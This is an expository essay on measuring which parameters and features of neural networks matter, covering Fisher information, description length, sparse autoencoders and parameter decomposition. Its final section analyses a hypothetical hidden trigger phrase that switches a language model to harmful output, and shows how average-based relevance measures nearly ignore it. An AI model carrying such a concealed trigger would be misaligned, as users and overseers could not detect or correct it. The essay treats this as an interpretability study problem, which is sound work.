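Whether a coupling grows under renormalization can depend on how the researcher rescales the system, as it did when Chen and colleagues merged neurons. A definition from statistics doesn't require choosing a rescaling: a change in a parameter is irrelevant if no observation at the available resolution could detect it. The model then makes practically the same predictions with either value, so anyone who wants a simpler model can use the more convenient one.

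*Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression. State-space compression, by contrast, shortens the description of what a system is doing at a given moment, as block spins and the information bottleneck do. In a network, the parameters are the weights and the state is the set of activations.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Suppose a model with parameters θ gives each outcome x the probability p(x|θ). The entries of its Fisher information matrix are

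g_ij = Σ p(x|θ) (∂ ln p/∂θ_i)(∂ ln p/∂θ_j),

where the sum runs over x. If the parameters change by small amounts δ_i, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately Σ g_ij δ_i δ_j/(2 ln 2) bits, summed over i and j. The matrix therefore measures how easily data can distinguish neighbouring parameter values.

The eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix are combinations of parameters. With n independent observations, a statistician can estimate the position along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ to within about 1/√(nλ). Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

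A standard example, which Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, is the sum of two decaying exponentials:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t).

Suppose the rates are 1.0 and 1.1, and we measure y at times 1, 2 and 3 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Each entry of the matrix is a sum of products of the derivatives of y. The diagonal entries are 0.231 and 0.172, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.199. The eigenvalues are 0.403 and 0.00041, which differ by a factor of about a thousand. The stiff direction corresponds to raising both rates together, and the sloppy direction to raising one and lowering the other by a similar amount.

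| Rates | y at time 1 | y at time 2 | y at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.7008 | 0.2461 | 0.0867 |
| 1.05 and 1.05 | 0.6999 | 0.2449 | 0.0857 |
| 1.05 and 1.15 | 0.6666 | 0.2227 | 0.0746 |

If the noise is only 0.01, a single set of three measurements separates the first and third rows by more than four standard errors. To separate the first and second rows by two standard errors, we would have to repeat the three measurements about 125 times. With less data than that, the one-parameter model 2e^(−1.05t) is as good as the original.

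The difference between the rates is the irrelevant detail here. Neither rate is irrelevant on its own, since both diagonal entries are large. Setting the second rate to zero would change the predictions a lot, because its term would then equal 1 at all times. To simplify a model, we have to move along the sloppy direction to a simpler model that makes similar predictions, rather than just delete a parameter.

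Quinn and colleagues show that many models, from cell biology to power networks, have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude and spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They attribute this mainly to the smoothness of the models' predictions. A model of a cell's signalling network keeps this kind of spectrum even when all its rate constants are set to one, so a separation of scales is not required. Because an evenly spaced spectrum has no gap between relevant and irrelevant directions, the cutoff depends on how accurate the predictions need to be.

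The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the parameters. If we express the second rate in units a thousand times smaller, the ratio of the two eigenvalues rises from about a thousand to about 300 million, even though the predictions don't change. Quinn and colleagues avoid this dependence by measuring how far the predictions can move along each direction before they reach the limit of what the model can produce.

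The matrix is also only a local approximation. When both rates are 1.05, its smaller eigenvalue is exactly zero, yet moving the rates apart to 1.0 and 1.1 still shifts the predictions by about 0.001. Networks have many such points. The local learning coefficient, a quantity related to description length, accounts for these higher-order effects.

### Relevance through an imperfect instrument

Bény and Osborne (2015), in *The renormalisation group via statistical inference*, give a definition that doesn't depend on units. Alice has a system, and Bob tries to work out its state from observations that pass through a noisy channel, such as a blurred lens. Consider a small change in the probability distribution of Alice's system. Its relevance, η, is the fraction of its distinguishability that survives the channel:

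η = (divergence that Bob can observe)/(divergence in Alice's system).

The definition takes both divergences to lowest order in the change. The most important changes for the definition are the eigenvectors of a map that sends a change through the channel and then back by Bayes' rule. Their relevance lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a particle's position has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ, and Bob's instrument adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. A shift in the mean has relevance η = τ²/(τ² + σ²), a change in the variance has relevance η², and a change in the asymmetry has relevance η³. If σ = 3τ, these relevances are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so Bob needs 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many observations to detect these changes as someone with a perfect instrument.

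Bob still has to decide how many of these changes to track. If he tracks nothing beyond the variance, he can replace a complicated distribution with a Gaussian that has the same variance. Suppose the energy is x²/2 + 0.001x⁴. Deleting the quartic term leaves a Gaussian with variance 1, but the true variance is about 0.988. Bob could detect this error with enough data, so he should use a Gaussian with variance 0.988 instead.

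To apply this definition to a network, a researcher has to specify the channel. A user who sees only sampled text has a much noisier view of a language model than an engineer who can read the probability of every token, so more differences in the weights are irrelevant to the user.

### How coarse observation compresses parameter space

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) had already calculated how the Fisher matrix changes as observations become coarser. In its first model, particles start at one site on a line and hop at each step. Seven parameters give the probabilities of staying put or moving up to three sites in either direction. An observer who records the particles' positions after one step can measure all seven parameters equally well, so the matrix's eigenvalues are all equal.

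After many steps, the eigenvalues spread out. According to the paper's formula for late times, waiting 100 times as long multiplies the eigenvalue for the average drift by 10. It divides the eigenvalue for the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread, by 10, and the one for asymmetry by 1,000. This explains why the diffusion equation needs so few terms, since finer details of the hops hardly affect where the particles are much later.

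The second model was a 64 by 64 Ising grid at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and various couplings between nearby spins. When the observer could see every spin, two eigenvalues were large and the rest were of similar size. Machta and colleagues hid half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remainder, and so on, without changing the underlying model. The two large eigenvalues, which correspond to the temperature and the field, barely shrank, while the others fell at every step.

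Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017) derived this pattern analytically in *Information loss under coarse-graining*. Coarse-graining preserves the information about relevant parameters, while information about irrelevant ones disappears at a rate set by their exponents under renormalization. In the earlier example of averaging random numbers in pairs, the information about the mean stays the same. If the numbers are nearly Gaussian, each step leaves half of the information about the variance, a quarter of the information about the third cumulant and an eighth of the information about the fourth.

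Multiplying the averages by √2 is reversible, so it doesn't change any of these fractions. The mean grows only under a suitable rescaling, but its information is preserved whatever rescaling we use. The result still depends on how the observer coarsens the data. Machta and colleagues point out that neither of their models is sloppy at the microscopic level, and that we shouldn't expect a hierarchy if experiments measure one parameter at a time.

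### Running inference backwards

The spins in a magnet have positions, which give an obvious way to coarsen observations. *Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) uses the amount of data instead of position, which works for any statistical model.

In Bayesian inference, a statistician starts with a probability distribution over parameter values and updates it with each observation. When the number of observations T is large, the distribution is approximately a Gaussian around the best estimate, with covariance g⁻¹/T. Predictions are averages over the parameter values that remain plausible. As T grows, the range of plausible values narrows and the predictions approach those of the true model.

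Berman and colleagues reverse the process by discarding data. Discarding 99% of it makes the range of parameter values ten times wider in every direction. The range may still be narrow along a stiff direction, but along a sloppy direction it now includes models that differ in many details, and averaging over them blurs those details. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (2022) had shown that this reversed inference has the same mathematical form as a continuous version of renormalization. The Fisher matrix sets the scale, so the method doesn't require parameters to have positions or neighbours. In very wide networks, the threshold between learnable and unlearnable kernel modes has a similar role.

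The correspondence is too general to imply that any particular network has a fixed point or only a few relevant directions, so this has to be tested by experiment.

In a small experiment of their own, Berman and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 20 numbers. They calculated the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix for the encoder's 15,680 weights, then set to zero every weight whose entry fell below a cutoff. They left the decoder unchanged.

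The network still reconstructed digits well after losing more than half of its encoder weights. The error barely rose until the cutoff reached about 0.1, where the distribution of entries had a large gap. Up to that cutoff, this method did better than removing weights at random or removing those closest to zero, but soon beyond it, removing the weights closest to zero worked better.

Greenspan and colleagues suggest that a good cutoff for interpreting a network should match the finest scale at which the network has learned structure, and they list gaps in a spectrum as one possible sign of that scale. The gap at 0.1 could be such a sign, but a simpler explanation may be that pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so the weights attached to them hardly affect the output on this dataset.

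The test also departs from the theory by using only the diagonal of the matrix, so it can't find sloppy combinations of parameters. In the two-exponential example, the diagonal entries of 0.231 and 0.172 don't show that one direction is a thousand times weaker than the other. The full matrix for the encoder would have had about 246 million entries, and for a large language model it would be far too big to store.

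The second departure is that the experiment deletes weights, while the theory averages over them. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by w, so the effect is roughly proportional to g_ii w², if we ignore interactions with other weights. Deleting a weight of 2 with g_ii = 0.05 has 100 times the effect of deleting a weight of 0.1 with g_ii = 0.2, but the experiment would delete the first weight sooner. This may be why removing the smallest weights eventually worked better. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already combined the two factors in a pruning method in 1990.

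### Removing weak directions from transformers

Engineers often rank directions in a weight matrix by singular value, which takes less computation. Any matrix is a sum of terms, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. Deleting the terms with the smallest singular values changes the matrix as little as possible for a given number of deleted terms.

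In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) tested whether these terms are dispensable in Pythia-410m, a language model with about 410 million parameters. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, deleted one group at a time from all matrices of the same type, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

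Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did great damage in every type of matrix. In the attention query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values mostly did less damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the transformer's neurons, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting some of the intermediate groups did.

*SLORR* (2026) gives perplexities for a more drastic test, which removes the smallest singular values from the matrices throughout a Llama model with 135 million parameters. The paper also tests models trained with a penalty that favors matrices that rely on fewer directions.

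| Parameters kept | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| 90% | 30.3 | 21.7 |
| 80% | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| 70% | 120 | 24.6 |
| 50% | 6,205 | 101 |

The percentages refer to parameters, and a shortened matrix has to be stored as two thinner ones, so keeping 90% of the parameters of a square matrix means keeping only 45% of its singular values. The weaker half of the singular values clearly matters in the ordinary model but matters much less in the model trained with the penalty. Whether weak directions can be dropped therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

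Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) may also change the answer. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning did not clearly change the final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on these directions and warn that pruning could undo a model's alignment.

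The comparison doesn't establish this, because in the first case the network could repair the damage during fine-tuning. The experiment also didn't involve alignment training. Other researchers have found that removing small singular values from selected matrices can improve performance. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) cautiously suggests that the removal may suppress competing associations or other distractions.

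### A small singular value is not a small effect

The singular value measures how much a matrix amplifies its input along a direction. The effect on the network's output also depends on how strongly the activations vary along that direction and on how later layers transform the result. For instance, a term with a singular value of 10 and a typical input of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with a singular value of 0.1 and a typical input of 10 contributes 1. Fisher information depends on all three factors.

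Staats and colleagues found signs of this in the weights. In several matrices, the input directions with the smallest singular values were closely aligned with patterns in the activations, which would be very unlikely in a random matrix. In Pythia, some of these alignments appeared only late in training. Training can shrink singular values as well as enlarge them, so a small one may be learned.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compared singular values with Fisher information directly. The unembedding is the matrix that turns a model's final activations into logits, so no later layer can compensate for a change. If the logits change by small amounts δ_t, the divergence between the old and new predictions, in natural units, is approximately

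F = ½ Σ p_t p_u (δ_t − δ_u)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of tokens t and u, and p_t is the probability of token t. Ordinary squared distance gives every pair the same weight. Suppose we raise one logit by 0.1 and lower another by 0.1. If each token has a probability of 50%, F is 0.005. If each has a probability of 0.001%, F is 50,000 times smaller, although the logits have moved just as far.

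Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families on 1,024 passages of web text. For each passage, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the activations along them with their average over other passages. Compared with random changes of the same length, these replacements moved the logits less but changed the predictions several times as much on average. This is because these directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's top candidates for the next token, even though the logits of most tokens hardly vary along them.

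Xu also deleted directions from the unembedding. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than deleting random ones did, while deleting those with the least effect on the prediction increased it less than random deletion. These results count against the singular value as a measure of relevance but support ranking directions by how much they change the predicted distribution, which is the idea behind Fisher information.

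Even this ranking depends on which texts go into the average. Changes along the weakest directions had a larger effect than random changes in only 47% to 68% of passages, depending on the model, and a tenth of the passages accounted for most of the extra loss. A sample without those passages would make these directions look much safer to delete.

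## Relevance as a saving in description length

Fisher information ranks directions in parameter space but often gives no natural cutoff. Rissanen's minimum description length principle provides one, because a detail is kept only if it saves more bits than it takes to state.

### Two-part codes

In a two-part code, a sender first transmits a model and then transmits the data with a code built for that model. The total length, which the principle seeks to minimize, is

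L(model) + L(data | model).

For example, suppose neighbouring spins in a long row match 55% of the time. A sender who ignores this needs 1 bit per spin, while one who first states the matching rate then needs only 0.993. Stating the rate for n spins takes about ½ log₂ n bits, because n observations determine it only to within about 1/√n and further digits would be wasted.

| Spins in the row | Cost of stating the rate, in bits | Saving on the data, in bits |
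|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 650 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 72 |

The matching rate is therefore irrelevant in a row of 100 spins and relevant in a row of 10,000, although the spins follow the same rule in both.

The total also depends on the kind of code. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential coding, in which the sender and receiver both train the same learning algorithm on the data sent so far and use its predictions to encode what comes next, so the sender never transmits a model. This suits neural networks, whose parameter count is a poor guide to their complexity. But because the model's bits aren't counted separately, it's harder to work out how many bits any one feature takes, so research on features mostly uses two-part codes.

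### Features as a code for activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a two-part code for a network's activations. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once. For each token, the sender then lists the active features and their values, from which the receiver reconstructs the activations to within a chosen tolerance. If L₀ features are active on average, each value takes B bits and the dictionary has D entries, the cost per token is at most about

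L₀(B + log₂ D) bits.

Identifying each active feature takes log₂ D bits. For an SAE trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7. The table compares this SAE with two extremes.

| Code | Values sent per token | Bits to identify each value | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 14.6 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One dictionary entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 1,999 | 2,006 |

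Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last code, but that is the product of 7 and 1,999, and their formula uses the sum, which is 2,006. With the correction, this code is shorter than the one for the raw activations. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, which supports their main point that a dictionary can be too sparse as well as too dense.

The comparison with raw activations is less convincing because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance. An ideal code for 768 independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance would need about 1,470 bits to reach the same accuracy, and fewer if the numbers were correlated, as activations are. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound, since common features could be given shorter labels. Much of the apparent saving may therefore come from the permitted error rather than from sparsity.

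The table also leaves out the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 entries take about 134 million bits, and the saving over raw activations exceeds that after about 34,000 tokens. Each entry takes 5,376 bits, so a feature shortens the total description only if it saves more than that over the whole dataset. A very rare feature may not, however much it matters when it appears. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the dictionary's size because it becomes negligible per token in a large dataset.

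But if bits sent only once don't count, a far shorter code exists. The text determines the activations, so the sender could transmit the network once and then just the tokens, at no more than 15.6 bits each. The receiver would recover the activations exactly but learn nothing about how the network works. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes with a separate requirement, independent additivity, under which the explanation of several features together must be approximately the sum of their individual explanations. The usual SAE decoder meets this requirement because it adds up one vector per active feature. Much of the code's interpretability therefore comes from this requirement, and description length is used only to choose among the codes that meet it.

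Ayonrinde and colleagues tested that choice on MNIST digits. They trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature values as coarsely as the tolerance allowed (to about 5 bits), and calculated the description length for each SAE. Narrow dictionaries used many small fragments of digits at once, and very wide ones contained near-copies of whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset and depends on how the features look.

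### When splitting a feature pays

When SAE features split as the dictionary grows, some splits add a useful distinction, but others produce dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Training for sparsity encourages both kinds, because a split can reduce the number of active features without adding error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues work out when a split also shortens the description. Suppose features A and B are each either on or off. An SAE can represent them with two dictionary entries, or with three that are never on together: A alone, B alone, and both. The second option always has a lower L₀. If the sender codes every entry separately, the two options cost

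H(p_A) + H(p_B) and H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) bits,

where p_AB is the probability that A and B are both on, and H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Suppose each feature is on for 10% of tokens:

| Both on | Two entries, coded separately | Three entries, coded separately | Either set, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
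| 2.5% | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

Splitting shortens the description once A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of roughly 0.16. Below that rate, the third entry adds more length than it saves.

The last column shows that this rule holds only when the sender codes each entry as if it were independent of the rest. Each set of entries determines the other, so a sender who codes the entries jointly needs the same number of bits for both, and description length favours neither.

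A different code can also remove the need to choose between broad and narrow features. If the sender reports whether "bird" is on only when "animal" is on, the description is shorter than with separate entries for birds and other animals. Minimizing a sparsity penalty would never produce this arrangement, because both features are on whenever a bird appears.

### From activations to weights

A short code for activations may reflect structure in the text more than structure in the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights can score close to those fitted to trained transformers when a language model rates how interpretable their features are, possibly because text already has a sparse structure that even a random network largely preserves.

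Parameter decomposition avoids part of this problem by looking for a short description of the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method splits a network's weights into components with three properties.

- Faithfulness. The components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality. The network needs as few components as possible to produce its output on any given input.
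- Simplicity. Each component involves as few layers, and as few independent directions in each weight matrix, as possible.

Each component assigns a value to every weight in the network, so one component can cover a mechanism spread over many neurons and several layers. In idealized form, the description length for an input is the total rank of the matrices in the components active on that input, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix.

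For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains those components to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and recovered the mechanisms with only small errors.

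The earlier version of the method needs too much memory for larger networks, since each component is as large as the network itself. The user also has to choose how many components are active, and gradient estimates can be wrong. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the changes in the next version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Its subcomponents have rank one and belong to a single matrix, so each can be stored as two lists of numbers. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter for each input.

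### Why the ablations are adversarial

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing some or all of its weights. Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once is not a sufficient test.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 1, and someone splits this weight into a sum of three components: 1, 1 and −1. They claim that the first handles English text, the second handles French text, and the third does nothing. On English text, removing the second and third together leaves the output unchanged, so the claim seems to hold. But removing only the third doubles the output, and removing only the second reduces it to zero. The separate English and French components are invented, and detecting this requires testing other combinations of components.

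The same trick could turn a large network into a lookup table with one component per training example, plus a final component that makes the sum correct. To prevent this, the method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded components is partly or fully removed. Each subcomponent has a predicted importance g between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies it by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

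where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 can take any strength. The training loss is the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks.

Stochastic parameter decomposition draws each r at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained a decomposition on random ablations alone, an optimizer could find combinations of unneeded subcomponents that made the output worse than random guessing. Random draws rarely hit such combinations, because the errors from thousands of subcomponents mostly cancel. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also trains the decomposition to withstand r values that an optimizer chooses to do as much damage as possible.

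An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add a tiny error of either sign. The errors typically add up to about 100 times the size of one, but an adversary that removed every circuit with a negative error would raise this to about 5,000 times. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same r values for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of noise in a single text.

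They also penalize subcomponents that are active often, because one subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms. For a subcomponent needed on f tokens in a batch, the penalty is about f log₂(1 + f). One subcomponent needed on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,610, while two needed on 256 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 4,100, so separating the mechanisms lowers the total. The penalty has a basis in description length, since errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more damage, so the sender has to specify it more precisely, which takes more bits.

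### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their decomposition of its 24 internal weight matrices used 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205, or about 2%, were needed per token. The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents left in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

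| What remains | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

A short list of subcomponents therefore reproduces most of the model's behaviour. The behaviour not reproduced is still substantial, because the last improvements in loss take most of the training.

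The results of the adversarial test were less favourable. The adversary altered only subcomponents that the method had labelled unneeded, yet the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 320-step attack made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable. They don't know how much is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole network.

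The evidence on splitting is better. When they gave the method between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat stricter count than the one above. For comparison, they trained transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation with a large dictionary of features. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Transcoders also lost more accuracy for a given number of active parts, but this disadvantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

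Some subcomponents correspond to recognizable operations. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions. Ablating one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to those tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had also picked the task because the model seemed to have subcomponents specifically for emoticons. Interventions like these are stronger evidence about mechanisms than a short code alone.

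### Which description should be short?

SAEs shorten the description of activations, and parameter decomposition shortens the description of the weights used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that interpretability needs a short description of the computation, which is not quite the same as either. A rank-one subcomponent takes few numbers to write down, but its effect passes through nonlinear functions, where it can interact with other subcomponents in complicated ways. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is and describe rank and frequency of use as stand-ins for one.

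Even for the weights alone, the length depends on what the receiver already has. Bushnaq and colleagues face this choice when they group subcomponents into larger components. A receiver with the full dictionary only needs to know which subcomponents are active. For the 67-million-parameter model, 205 labels of 13.3 bits each come to about 2,700 bits per token. A receiver without the dictionary needs the subcomponents themselves, which is at least 315,000 numbers. The cost function for grouping adds the two kinds of cost,

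Σ s_i(log₂ k + α r_i),

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i is active, r_i is its total rank, and the sum runs over the groups. The user sets α by hand. A large α favours small groups that are quick to inspect, and a small α favours fewer, larger ones. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, because most subcomponents were interpretable without grouping.

### The description length of a whole network

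A two-part code can also measure the complexity of a whole trained network by how precisely the sender has to state its weights. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, stating the parameters takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits for n observations, or ½ log₂ n per parameter, as in the row of spins. Networks can need far fewer bits because many different weight settings give almost the same predictions.

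Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that a two-part code exists whose excess length, compared with a code built from the true distribution, is

λ log₂ n bits

to leading order. Here λ is not an eigenvalue but the learning coefficient, a quantity from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε^λ. A small λ means that the good region stays large, so a rough statement of the weights is enough. The proof assumes independent observations and a model that can represent their true distribution exactly.

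The earlier sum of two decaying exponentials shows how the learning coefficient λ differs from Fisher information. If the true rates are clearly different, changing either one by δ raises the loss in proportion to δ². Each parameter contributes ½ to λ, so λ = 1. If both rates are 1.05, moving them apart by δ changes the predictions only in proportion to δ², and the loss in proportion to δ⁴. That direction contributes ¼ instead of ½, so λ = ¾. With a million observations, the code uses about 15 bits for the parameters instead of 20. The Fisher information is zero both in that direction and in a direction that never affects the predictions, but the first contributes ¼ to λ and the second contributes nothing.

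The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the region around one particular set of trained weights. Researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how much the average loss rises. Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument that links λ to practical compression. If a network has d weights and can tolerate a rise in loss of ε, each weight needs about

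(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

They tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in each model's training, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. Over a large range of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), so networks with larger coefficients were harder to compress.

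This is good evidence that the estimates track compressibility, but weaker evidence for the formula. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. It also holds only for small ε, whereas a rise of 0.5 in the loss increases perplexity by about 65%. Because λ can't exceed d/2, the formula's leading term allows at most half a bit per weight at that tolerance, so the constants it omits must matter. Both quantities also rose during training, which could make them strongly correlated without a direct link. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true values.

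The coefficient indicates how much compression to expect when simplifying a network. It is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't identify which features or weights to keep.

### Short and understandable

Even after the tolerance and the data are fixed, the length of an explanation can be measured in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, GPT-2's layer 8 has 768 activations, while its SAE has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. The SAE is simpler if we count only active entities, but more complicated if we count all of them.

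A short explanation can also be wrong about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two research groups found apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradicted each other. Choosing the shorter one wouldn't show which mechanism the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly argues that SAE features are not the only way to decompose a network's activity, so they don't establish what its mechanisms are.

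Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, respond to both problems by changing how length and faithfulness are defined. They require that a reader could reconstruct each part of the model from its explanation, within a tolerance the user sets. This is stricter than matching the final output, and the test can include interventions as well as ordinary data. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the smallest sum of representation complexity and interpretation complexity. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity is the number needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has.

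Splitting a model into different parts improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. This is why the code that sends the whole network followed by the tokens fails as an explanation. It is short, but its only part is the network, which the reader still doesn't understand.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to representations that are easier to interpret. In practice, the difficulty then lies in choosing the code, because someone has to know in advance which representations people will find easy. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones, conjecturing that people can understand most of the regularities a capable model uses. The usefulness of such a code depends on this conjecture, although the theorems hold without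 it.

Interpretation complexity also varies between readers. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have had more success reducing representation complexity. The GPT-2 SAE saves up to 3,971 bits per token in representation, but the reader has to learn what 25,000 features mean instead of 768 activations. This is worthwhile if the features are much easier to understand one at a time, which researchers have to test with people or with predictions about the model's behaviour.

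## Rare behaviour and worst cases

A short, easily understood explanation can still leave out something a network does only once in a million inputs. Most of the definitions of relevance average over a distribution of inputs, so they give little weight to details that matter only on rare inputs.

### One trigger under each definition

Suppose a certain phrase appears in one input in a million. A feature in a language model detects the phrase and switches the model from a harmless answer to a harmful one. Let T be 1 if the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The entropy of T is

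−10⁻⁶ log₂ 10⁻⁶ − (1 − 10⁻⁶) log₂(1 − 10⁻⁶) = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits,

and T can't carry more information than this about any output.

| Definition | Score of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Information about an output | At most 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits |
| Information about distant variables | At most 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ bits |
| Saving in description length | Negative until about 61 million inputs |
| Fisher information | A millionth of its value on inputs with the phrase |
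| Eigenvalue of a kernel mode | Proportional to the phrase's frequency |

The row of spins carried 0.008 bits across a buffer of nine spins, nearly 400 times as much as the trigger can carry.

The description-length figure assumes that the code stores the feature's direction as 768 8-bit numbers, or 6,144 bits, and that each use of the feature saves 100 bits. The total saving then matches the storage after about 61 uses. The Fisher figure applies to a parameter that affects predictions only when the phrase is present. Estimating it from random inputs takes a million times as many observations as estimating it from inputs that all contain the phrase.

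A detail's growth under renormalization doesn't depend directly on how often the detail matters. But growth in this sense requires a fixed point, and the studies described earlier did not establish one for the features of a trained language model.

The exact information bottleneck also keeps the trigger. If the harmful answer never occurs without the trigger phrase, the two are perfectly correlated, so the description includes the trigger as soon as β exceeds 1. But at β = 5, leaving it out worsens the objective by less than 0.0001 bits, a difference that an approximate method is unlikely to detect.

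If an error averages δ over all inputs, it can be as large as δ/p on an input with probability p. An average error of 0.01 bits therefore allows an error of 10,000 bits on a trigger with probability one in a million, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

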